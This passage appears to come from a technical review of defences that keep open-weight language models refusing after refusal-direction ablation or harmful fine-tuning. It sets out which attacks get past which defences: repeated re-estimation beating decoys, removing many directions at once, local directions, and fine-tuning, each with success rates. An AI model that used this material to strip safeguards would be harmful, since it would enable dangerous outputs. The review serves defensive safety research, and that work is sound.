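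Neither check fully settles the matter, because the term also helps against weight edits. After the difference in means was removed, harm was 0.052 for INSEP with the term and 0.270 without it. Dropping prefill attacks from the ranking doesn't remove this benefit. A fairer test would add the term to every defence and repeat all the attacks, but the researchers report only prefill results for ReFAT with the term.

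### Separating prompts without controlling refusal

Brugere and colleagues tested whether harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by measuring their separation at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, using new prompts. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Along the difference in means, AUC fell from 0.997 before training to 0.488 afterwards. The squared distance between the two groups' averages fell from 5.06 to 0.05.

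Another direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. This whitened direction takes account of how much the activations vary:

w = Σ⁻¹r

As in the LEACE formula, r is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also points out that trained classifiers can separate two groups better than the line between their averages because they use every activation.

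Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 0.3 along one axis and by 0.05 along another, and activations vary independently along the two, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.01. The difference in means, r = (0.3, 0.05), points mostly along the first axis. Along r, the averages are only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so if both groups follow bell curves, the AUC is about 0.53, barely above chance. Along the second axis, the averages are five standard deviations apart, and the AUC is above 0.999. Whitening finds the second axis by dividing each gap by the variance, which gives 0.3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.03 for the first axis and 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500 for the second.

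The AUC can stay close to 1 even when the two groups move much closer together. In a longer experiment on the same model, the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along the best linear direction fell from 18.6 standard deviations to 4.7 after the usual 150 training steps, and to 2.7 after 900. The AUC stayed above 0.99 at all three points, because a gap of a few standard deviations still separates the groups almost completely. Training therefore brought the prompts closer along the whitened direction too, but they still overlapped little.

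The whitened direction looks like an obvious replacement target for an attacker, so the researchers removed it from the model. The table shows the resulting harm.

| | Difference in means removed | Whitened direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-1B | 0.540 | 0.395 |
| With INSEP | 0.032 | 0.036 |

The original model's harm score was about 0.08 without an attack, and removing the whitened direction raised it. Removing the difference in means raised it more, even though the whitened direction separated the prompts slightly better. With INSEP, removing either direction had almost no effect.

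A direction can therefore show which prompts are harmful without controlling whether the model refuses them. Brugere and colleagues note that the whitened direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts at the original model's first layer, before any of the processing that leads to refusal. The direction probably reflects the words and topics in the prompts. Even a representation of harmfulness need not control refusal directly, since Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

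Outside refusal too, a direction that classifies well can steer less effectively than another. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that differences in means classified true and false statements about as accurately as trained classifiers did, but had more influence on the model's output. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's decisions to use external tools. In Llama-3.1 70B, a trained classifier separated the steps where the model wrote code from those where it only reasoned, with an AUC of 1.000. Steering along the classifier's direction still left 1.235 tool calls per mathematics question, while steering along the difference in means left 0.235.

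*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a true/false classifier for Gemma-2 9B into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the classifier changed 6%.

Better separation sometimes goes with more control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared three directions meant to predict when a model would abandon its answer. Removing the directions with classification scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are not much evidence, and the whitened direction in the model with INSEP shows that even near-perfect separation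 doesn't guarantee control.

These findings support INSEP's choice of target. In ordinary models, the difference in means has unusually strong control over behaviour, so disrupting that direction first makes sense, while preserving harmless ways of distinguishing prompts.

### What kind of invariance INSEP achieves

INSEP makes harmful and harmless prompts overlap along only one direction in the model's activations. Nonlinear classifiers applied to the same activations could still easily tell the full distributions apart, with AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.97, or almost 1 after whitening.

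Attackers who estimate the refusal direction in a model defended with INSEP still get a fairly consistent result, but removing that direction no longer switches off refusal. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from separate sets of 300 prompts, the average cosine similarity between the estimates fell from 0.99 in the original model to about 0.8 in the defended ones. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

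INSEP's more important achievement is that the model keeps refusing under the attacks in the benchmark. This doesn't seem to require harmful and harmless prompts to overlap perfectly. When an attacker estimated the refusal direction from a different collection of prompts, the AUC along it rose to 0.65, but removing that direction produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

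It is less clear how the defended model decides to refuse. If an attacker removes the exact difference in means at some layer, the averages there become equal, and no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. The two-axis example has the same limitation, because removing r would equalise the averages on both axes. A real model could still use nonlinear differences at that layer, or linear signals at other layers or token positions, where the difference in means points in a different direction. Brugere and colleagues don't establish which of these the model uses, so it is hard to predict which new attack would work.

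### Other token positions

INSEP reduces separability at the last token of the prompt, where most attacks estimate the refusal direction. But a chat prompt has several fixed tokens after the user's request, and an attacker can estimate the direction at any of them. Brugere and colleagues tested the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B. When they removed the difference in means, harm was 0.039 at the position used in training and 0.128 at the position before it, compared with 0.453 and 0.763 for the undefended model.

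When an attacker searched over both layers and positions and could choose among three kinds of weight edit, the worst-case harm score on the defended model was 0.328. It was 0.146 in the main benchmark, where attackers used only the last position. The undefended model reached 0.795 in the wider search.

Training INSEP on all five positions reduced the worst-case harm to 0.133, though this varied a good deal between training runs. The combined score barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.671, but training took 500 steps instead of 150. This weakness seems fixable if the defender knows which positions an attacker might use.

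### Local directions

Another way round INSEP is to use several directions instead of one. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) argues that harmful prompts spread over a curved region of activation space, so a single average describes them poorly. Its attack finds several centres within that region and computes a direction from the harmless average to each. These centres may differ from the harmless average even if the overall harmful and harmless averages are equal.

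This was the strongest attack against INSEP on four of the eight models, with an average harm score of 0.113, compared with 0.418 for undefended models. Local directions therefore weaken the defence without breaking it. Choosing the most separable prompts may help against this attack because the model then trains on different parts of the harmful region, although random selection did almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B.

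Brugere and colleagues suggest reducing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along several axes at once, but they have not tried it. This would probably be harder to do without damaging the model, because reducing separation along each additional axis removes another signal that later layers might need for refusal.

### Attacks that do not compare averages

An attacker can also exploit the differences that INSEP leaves in how harmful and harmless activations vary. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) describes an attack that makes harmful activations match harmless ones in both mean and covariance. On Llama models, it worked better than removing the difference in means. INSEP's training changes the spread of the two groups along the refusal direction but doesn't require their covariances to match, and the benchmark doesn't include this attack.

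A more serious limitation is that Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by its effect on the defended model's answers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found refusal directions this way. On undefended models, removing these directions worked about as well as removing the difference in means, and subtracting them worked better on average. They also did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores. This kind of search doesn't depend on a gap between the harmful and harmless averages, so INSEP may not make it much harder.

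The failed attack with the whitened direction doesn't show how such a search would turn out. The researchers chose that direction because it separated the prompts, whereas this search is for directions that control refusal. They also removed only one direction, and the experiments with INLP showed that removing one direction can leave many others that carry the same concept.

Other attacks don't use refusal directions. One edit Young tested adjusts the weights so that the model processes harmful prompts more like harmless ones, and Young warns that defences built around estimating a direction may become less useful against such methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data doesn't need a refusal direction either, and INSEP offers almost no protection against it.

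Brugere and colleagues know of no attack that edits the weights using a nonlinear estimate of refusal, but they expect one to appear. An attacker could start from the nonlinear classifiers that still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the defended model, but would have to find a difference between the two that controls refusal.

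## Planting false signals for the attacker to remove

INSEP shrinks the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction an attacker measures. Three other defences from 2026 keep the model's refusal behaviour and corrupt that measurement. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a large false signal on harmful prompts. Bait-and-Recover disturbs the activations at one layer and repairs them at the next. Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (AMRA) moves the refusal signal onto random vectors and adjusts the weights that use it. The developer builds all of these changes into the weights, so the defended model runs like any other.

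### How a decoy takes over the difference in means

DDO edits a few neurons in the model's MLPs. Each neuron takes two readings of its input, passes one through a gate, multiplies them and writes the product along a fixed output vector. Muhamed and colleagues set both readings to the refusal direction and the output to a decoy vector u at right angles to it. If the input's position along the refusal direction is a, the neuron writes:

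decoy = s × βa² × σ(βa) × u

Here s and β are constants that control the decoy's strength, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. The decoy almost vanishes when a is clearly negative and grows with a² when a is large and positive, so doubling a large refusal signal quadruples the decoy.

Suppose activations have a harm coordinate and an unused one, and the model refuses when the harm coordinate exceeds 2. Harmful prompts lie at (4, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A decoy adds 40 to the second coordinate on harmful prompts. The difference in means becomes (4, 40), so the attacker's unit vector is about (0.10, 0.995), which points almost entirely along the decoy. Removing this direction from an activation at (4, 0) gives (3.96, −0.40), and the model still refuses.

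However, this works only if the decoy is missing from the activation when the attacker removes the direction. If the activation is (4, 40), removing the direction takes it to (0, 0) and the model answers. The attacker's direction tilts only slightly towards refusal, but the activation has such a large component along that direction that removing it cancels the whole refusal signal.

The attack itself may switch the decoy off, because removing the refusal direction at early layers, before any decoys, would keep the gates shut. If later layers then compute refusal again, the attacker is removing a decoy that is no longer there. A decoy in fixed proportion to the refusal signal would lack this advantage, because it would return whenever the signal did. Muhamed and colleagues tried a decoy like this, and an attacker who measured the defended model succeeded 92% of the time. Rotating the refusal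 direction to a new position also failed, with attacks succeeding 68% of the time.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction):

overlap ≤ q ÷ (D − m)

D is the decoy's strength in the attacker's measurement, m is the size of everything else in it, and q is the part of m that lies along the refusal direction. The bound holds only if the decoys are exactly at right angles to the refusal direction and stronger than everything else combined. In the example, the bound is 4 ÷ (40 − 4) ≈ 0.11, and the true overlap is 0.10.

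An attacker who removes several directions could remove both the decoy and refusal. If the attacker removes k directions, D becomes the strength of the k-th strongest independent decoy pattern, so a single decoy offers no guarantee beyond k = 1. DDO can create more patterns by making neurons read slightly different directions, but the patterns then have to share a fixed budget. Splitting the example's decoy of strength 40 into four equal ones leaves each with a strength of 20, which weakens the bound from 0.11 to 0.25. Experiments on Llama-3 8B showed a similar trade-off. Going from one decoy neuron per layer to four raised the success rate of attacks that remove one direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered it from 5% to 2% for attacks that remove 16.

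The bound limits the angle between two directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, because the damage also depends on how much of the removed direction the activation contains, as the example shows. To connect overlap to harmful answers, the researchers assume that compliance rises at most in proportion to overlap, which they label a modelling assumption. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who measures the model again after a removal.

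### Training the decoys

Decoys at right angles to refusal are not enough. With random ones, removing the difference in means still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama-3 8B, compared with 85.1% without a defence. DDO therefore trains the decoy vectors, leaving the rest of the model fixed, with a loss that has four terms:

loss = refusal + retention + λ × confusion + first token

The refusal term rewards refusing harmful prompts, and the retention term penalises changes to the output on harmless ones. The confusion term simulates the attack by estimating the difference in means on the defended model and removing it, then penalises any resulting change in the output. The last term rewards starting the answer with a word such as "Sorry" instead of "Sure". Without it, the model could satisfy the other terms by agreeing and then refusing halfway through the sentence.

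Attack success was 1.8% with all four terms, but rose to 43.2% without the confusion term and to 41.8% without the first-token term. Like ReFAT, DDO therefore relies heavily on training against the attack, so its effectiveness is only partial evidence for the geometric explanation.

The decoys' position also affects how often the model refuses before any attack. Placing them in the layers that produce refusal cut Gemma-2 9B's refusal rate from 93% to 68%, while placing them in earlier layers left it at 93%. A training run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences tested alongside it, though developers also need to search for good settings.

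### Results against one measurement

On Llama-3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with several trained defences, including RepBend, which fine-tunes the model to reshape its activations on harmful prompts. The first three columns give attack success, and the last gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack.

| | Difference in means removed | Automated weight-edit search | Repeated re-estimation, worst round | Harmless requests answered |
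|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% | 94.8% |
| DDO, one decoy neuron per layer | 1.8% | 18.0% | – | 91.6% |
| DDO, eight varied readers | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% | 94.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | – | 20.8% |

When the attacker removed a single estimate, DDO matched the best trained defences, and the model refused far fewer harmless requests with DDO than with LAT or ReFAT. Its MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%. In five other model families, attack success after DDO ranged from zero on Gemma-2 and Mistral to 8% on Qwen3.

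More data did not help the attacker. The success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts in each group grew from 32 to 1,024, so the decoys bias the estimate instead of just making it noisy.

The weight-edit search was more effective, and RepBend resisted it much better than DDO did. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning spreads refusal over many parameters, while DDO's edits are easier to isolate.

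### Measuring again after each removal

An attacker can get past a limited number of decoys by repeating the estimate. The attacker removes the estimated direction, measures what still separates harmful from harmless prompts, and removes that as well. Each round can remove a decoy, until the real refusal signal is the largest difference left.

The version of DDO with eight varied readers held attack success to zero in the first round and 10% in the second, but it rose to 65% in the fifth. All eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so the defence adds little computing time.

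The attack lowers the quality of the defended model's responses. By the fifth round, its MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17. Without a defence, the attacker reached 73% in one round, and the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47.

The worst-case figures ignore this damage, and accounting for it changes how the defences compare. A separately tuned version of DDO had a worse worst case than the first version, at 75%, but its quality score at that point had fallen to 2.95. If an attacker needs a model that scores at least 6, the worst case for the tuned version is 52%, compared with 58% for RepBend and 65% for the first version. ReFAT never reached a score of 6 under attack, even in rounds where it refused almost everything. This cut-off is arbitrary, and an attacker who accepted lower quality would get more out of all of these models.

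Removing many directions at once can also defeat DDO. Against the version with a single reader, the attack's success rate rose from 4% with one direction to 39% with 16 and 79% with 32, close to the undefended model's 80%. The 39% for 16 directions is far above the 5% in the experiment on multiple decoys, so DDO's resistance to this attack seems to depend a lot on how the developer sets it up.

### Disturbing one layer and repairing it at the next

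*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) relies on attackers reading the residual stream between layers. It adds a small set of weights, the bait, to one layer's MLP. The bait initially detects harmful prompts and cancels part of their signal along the refusal direction. It also writes a side signal at right angles to that direction, to help the next layer restore what was cancelled. The next layer's recovery weights start out as the opposite of the bait. In the first section's example, the bait might move a harmful request from (5, 1) to (1, 1), and the next layer would return it to (5, 1).

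Training adjusts the bait to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and penalises disturbances smaller than a fifth of the activation's normal length. It adjusts the recovery weights to restore the activation to its original value after the next layer. Training updates each set of weights only for its own goal, because otherwise the easiest way to improve recovery would be to weaken the bait. The researchers treat alternate layers first, then those in between. On Qwen3 4B, separation at the bait layers fell by between a quarter and a half, leaving much of the original difference measurable.

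The defence was tested with an automated search for the weight edit that leaves the fewest refusals. To keep the attacker from wrecking the model, the search strictly limited how far the edit could change the model's output on harmless prompts. The table gives the lowest refusal rate the search found, so higher figures are better for the defender.

| | Original, strict limit | Defended, strict limit | Defended, loosest limit |
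|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11% | 60% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 82% | 59% |
| Mean | 16.25% | 71.75% | 54% |

The defence reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Average accuracy on a revised version of MMLU fell by 0.1 points, although the smallest Gemma lost 3.9 points on a test of following instructions. The protection is weaker than the mean indicates if the attacker tolerates more change, since the search could make the defended Qwen3 8B refuse only a third of harmful requests.

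The defence is also weaker when the attacker estimates one global direction for the whole model than when the attacker estimates a separate direction for each layer. Under the strict limit, the lowest refusal rate averaged 72% for global estimates and 83.25% for separate ones. A global search may be able to take its direction from a layer that the bait doesn't disturb.

The defence even made the two Qwen models easier to attack using separate estimates. Their lowest refusal rates fell from 94% to 81% and from 99% to 88%. These attacks barely worked on the original models, so the false signals may have disrupted a safeguard that was already adequate.

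The main gap in the evidence is that the attacker always used the ordinary difference in means, without adjusting for the bait. *Bait-and-Recover* lists more robust estimators as an open question and does not compare its defence with others.

### Replacing the refusal signal with aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. For a single direction, the AMRA edit is:

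W → W − r̂r̂ᵀW + a r̂ᵀW

Here r̂ is the main direction along which the matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and a is a random vector called the alias. The first two terms on the right are the abliteration edit. The third writes the removed signal along a instead. AMRA then adjusts every later matrix that reads from the stream to keep its output as close as possible to what it was before the edit.

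An alias is a fixed substitute for the refusal signal, so an attacker who recomputes the difference in means might find it, as happened with the rotated direction in the DDO experiments. But AMRA uses different aliases for different matrices, and one direction can't fully cover them all. To test this, Truong estimated a new direction on each defended model and removed it from the weights. The results are refusal scores, not percentages, and a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse.

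| | Llama-3 8B, original | Llama-3 8B, AMRA | Gemma-2 9B, original | Gemma-2 9B, AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before the attack | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after the attack | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
| School mathematics | 70.2% | 68.8% | 56.2% | 33.6% |
| MMLU | 69.1% | 68.8% | 74.1% | 69.3% |

AMRA helped Llama modestly, with little downside. It raised Gemma's refusal score much more, but the score stayed negative and the model lost two fifths of its accuracy in mathematics. Truong attributes this loss to the larger edits on Gemma, where AMRA replaced four directions per matrix, compared with one on Llama. Activations that only partly match a replaced direction pick up random noise, and the later adjustments don't remove all of it. This may also explain the incoherent answers that Brugere and colleagues got with AMRA in their eight-model comparison.

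The scores are hard to translate into risk. Truong reports harmful-answer rates of at most 2% on both models, with or without AMRA, and these rates appear to describe the models before the attack. The experiments cover only one attack, and Truong acknowledges that nonlinear classifiers or repeated searches might get past the aliases.

### Is this security through obscurity?

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the developer used DDO. They invoke Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a secret key.

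The researchers' main evidence that DDO still works when attackers know about it comes from attempts to find and disable the edited neurons before removing the refusal direction. These attempts raised the attack success rate to between 12% and 17%, compared with 80% on the undefended model. The neurons are hard to find because the attacker searches for them using the same corrupted estimate of the refusal direction. But the tests used simple search rules, and the edited neuron stood out in one late layer of the Yi model. The default edit also leaves a statistical trace in the weights. The researchers describe how to disguise this trace but did not do so in the models they tested.

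A similar idea has fared poorly in image recognition. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) proposed planting weak spots in an image classifier so that images altered to fool it would produce recognisable activations. The method detected standard attacks well, but the paper also reports two adaptive attacks that effectively broke the basic version. Carlini then reduced its detection rate to 0% in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The designers responded by adding randomness and using more layers.

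This history makes the DDO results under repeated re-estimation more informative than its 1.8% under the standard attack. It also means that Bait-and-Recover and AMRA have not yet been put through the most relevant test. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a layer that makes attacks harder but does not guarantee complete protection. That seems fair, although for an attacker who can automate the extra rounds, the main difficulty left is the loss of quality.

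*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous requests once an attacker removes its refusals. In seven of eight models, judges found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of these answers. The attacker must then tell good answers from bad ones. Combining the most common elements from 64 Qwen3 14B answers per request gave a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. A perfect checker of each element would have raised this to 41.7%.

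### Keeping the original weights private

These defences depend on keeping the original model secret, because anyone who has it can remove its refusals directly and ignore the defended version. Truong therefore says that developers must apply AMRA before they first release a model, and Russinovich says that *Fool's Gold* would give no protection if the original were public. Muhamed and colleagues exclude an attacker with the original from their tests. The attacker in *Bait-and-Recover* likewise works only from the released model, though the paper does not discuss what would happen if the original were public.

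These defences only help if the undefended version of a model is not public, because an attacker would otherwise download that version. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to the many modified models they distribute, since it takes only minutes, but this would not protect models whose undefended versions are already public. The experiments on all three defences used public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones.

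An attacker might also need only a close relative of the private original. DDO leaves the real refusal direction in use, so an attacker who estimated it from a similar public model would avoid the decoys. The direction's source mattered in Xie and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers, which worked far better with the original model's direction than with the defended model's own. A developer who privately fine-tunes a public model and then adds decoys could be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

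The results also assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning requires no estimate of the refusal direction, and *Bait-and-Recover* does not claim to stop it. The paper notes that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training.

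## Safeguards against fine-tuning tested with simpler attacks

The defences described so far mostly do not consider an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples. Such retraining is cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other defences target harmful fine-tuning, and their developers tested them mainly against that attack. Researchers have since tried abliteration on models protected against fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on models protected against abliteration. Protection against one attack has mostly not worked against the other.

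### Simulating the attack during training

ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do something similar for fine-tuning. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
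2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the same attack would do less damage.

In full, TAR minimises:

loss = λ₁ × (average unsafety after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on harmless text)

The second term also keeps activations on harmless text close to their starting values. An exact version of step 3 would trace how each original weight affects every step of the simulated attack, which takes too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original weights.

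The defence depends heavily on how unsafety is measured. When the researchers rewarded a high loss on harmful text, the model learned to make the loss spike in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions on that text worked better and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

TAR did well at restricting hazardous knowledge. Before any defence, Llama-3 8B answered 70.5% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and accuracy after attack still averaged only 35.2% across as many as 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With four other methods, accuracy after attack was 61% to 66%. However, TAR also greatly reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%, and some attacks that train only a small set of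 added weights overcame the defence.

The gain was much smaller when Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score before any attack from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang accept that an attacker can train the model on harmful data, and try to make the result useless. Their method, SEAM, relies on gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the weights raises a loss fastest. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM minimises:

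loss = U + αR + β × cos(g₁, g₂)

U rewards poor prediction of harmful answers, and R rewards refusals of the same requests. The last term pushes g₁, the gradient of the harmful loss, and g₂, the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, in opposite directions. A small fine-tuning step of size η subtracts ηg₁ from the weights, which changes the ordinary loss by about −η × g₁ᵀg₂. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1. The step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08, so the attacker's model loses general ability as it learns to give harmful answers. U adds to the damage by forcing the attacker to take more steps.

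Training on the cosine term would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model. SEAM estimates them by recomputing each gradient after a tiny change to the weights and taking the difference.

In one test on Llama-2 7B, the researchers trained the SEAM defence on seven categories of harm, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on seven others. After the weakest attack, the unprotected model scored 27.1 out of 100 for harmfulness and the protected model scored 11.7. After the strongest, the scores were 77.5 and zero, but the protected model's average on four tests of general ability had fallen from 50.9 to 26.6. When only a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful, the scores were 76.6 and 9.5, and the protected model kept its general ability.

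Removing the cosine term left general ability largely intact after an attack, which confirms that this term causes the collapse. It also suggests that the trap works only when an attacker follows the harmful gradient, which abliteration doesn't do.

### Replacing harmful information with noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the material that harmful fine-tuning builds on. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes this aim from merely keeping a model's outputs safe. The loss has three terms:

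loss = S + αN − βH

S is the prediction error on harmless text, and H is the error on harmful text, which training increases. N measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. Increasing H alone mostly changed the last layers, leaving information about harmful text in the earlier ones. N applies at every layer. The rationale is that a model's output can't carry more information about the input than its activations do, so if the activations were pure noise, fine-tuning would have nothing to recover.

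Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on 10,000 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. After defensive training with representation noising, the same fine-tuning raised the score only to 0.12, compared with 0.70 for a version of the defence without the noise term. The protection depended on changing the early layers, and it disappeared when the first ten were frozen during defensive training.

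Harmful and harmless text still separated along one of the main directions of variation in the activations, although a linear classifier identified harmful inputs less accurately than before. This approach may therefore not stop abliteration, because the attack needs only one useful direction.

The defence can also fail against fine-tuning itself. Rosati and colleagues report that stronger training or harmful questions from a different dataset can defeat it. They left attacks on activations to future work.

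Harmful fine-tuning did not make harmfulness easier for their classifiers to detect in the original model's activations, which suggests that the attack mainly uses information already present. If so, an attacker may be able to use that information without training.

### Invariance to later fine-tuning

A fourth method tries to keep unlearned knowledge from returning. Developers who remove hazardous knowledge from a model often find that later fine-tuning restores it, even on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, address this with a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training one model to work well across several environments. They treat a fine-tuning task as an environment:

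loss = F + γK + λ × (slope of L(w) at w = 1)²

F rewards forgetting the hazardous material, and K preserves other knowledge. L(w) is the model's loss on the fine-tuning task with all its output scores multiplied by w. If the model is at an optimum for that task, rescaling its outputs can't lower the loss, so the slope of L is zero. If the loss would fall by 0.5 for each unit increase in w, the slope is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.25λ.

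This condition is weak in theory. Multiplying the output scores by w is the same as scaling the output layer's weights together, which is one of billions of possible changes. Fine-tuning could still change the other weights when the slope is zero, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first applied an existing unlearning method to Zephyr 7B, which raised its error rate on biological-weapons questions from 36% to 68%. Fine-tuning on six unrelated tasks brought the average error rate back down to 42%, but it stayed at 65% for a model trained with the penalty. The penalty used only school mathematics problems, so its benefit extended to tasks it had not covered. Adding two more datasets didn't help. Fine-tuning on the hazardous texts themselves still partly undid the unlearning, lowering the error rate from 68% to 54%. On Llama-3 8B, a version of the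 method matched TAR's average error rate of 70% with about two hours of training instead of 124.

The penalty is meant to keep knowledge forgotten while further training changes the weights. This invariance differs from both kinds discussed in the first section, because the penalty neither makes activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap nor trains the model to behave the same way after someone removes a direction.

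The researchers' explanation also concerns weights. They compared the change that unlearning made to the weights with the change that later fine-tuning made. Without the penalty, the cosine similarity between the two changes was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. With the penalty, it was 0.09, so the changes were nearly orthogonal. A steering attack changes activations, and abliteration makes one particular edit that ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to find. The penalty controls neither, so any protection against these attacks would have to come from the unlearning itself.

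### Abliterating the protected models

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether protection against fine-tuning extends to attacks that involve no training. They applied SEAM and the refusal version of TAR to Llama-3.1 8B, then tried abliteration and a simple prefill attack. The table gives attack success on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, and each model's MMLU score before the attacks.

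| | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% | 47.4% |

SEAM gave little protection against abliteration. TAR appears to have done much better, but the model had already lost 20 points on MMLU, so some of its resistance may be a side effect of general damage to the model. But TAR failed to protect a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, where abliteration raised attack success from 5% to 76%.

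The scoring favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 separate edits to each model and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models answered it, so the judge had many more chances to label a response harmful, including by mistake, than in the test without an attack. A single edit, chosen in advance on other prompts, still succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. SEAM therefore clearly fails, while the 26% for TAR applies to an attacker who can try many edits and recognise a useful answer.

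TAR's results on two other benchmarks are less certain because the paper gives conflicting figures for the same full search. The figures are 62% and 68% on AdvBench, and 33% and 77% on HarmBench.

Kuo and colleagues argue that defences against fine-tuning wrongly assume that attackers need to teach a model harmful behaviour. The model has already learned much of the knowledge in pretraining, so an attacker often only has to stop it from refusing. Their experiments support this for safeguards that preserve refusal, but don't cover the version of TAR that restricts hazardous knowledge, which had the better results against fine-tuning.

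In a plot of activations after abliteration, harmful and harmless prompts separated more clearly with TAR than with SEAM. The researchers suggest that this separation helps the model refuse, which would explain the difference between the two defences. INSEP makes the two groups overlap along the refusal direction while keeping refusals in place, so clear separation along that direction isn't necessary for refusal. Separation elsewhere in the activations could still matter.

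### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), one of the defences in the INSEP benchmark. It has the same structure as TAR, with abliteration in place of simulated fine-tuning. During training, ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer and tries removing each from its own layer's weights. It keeps the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, and trains against it:

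loss = −log(E₁) + 2 × E₂

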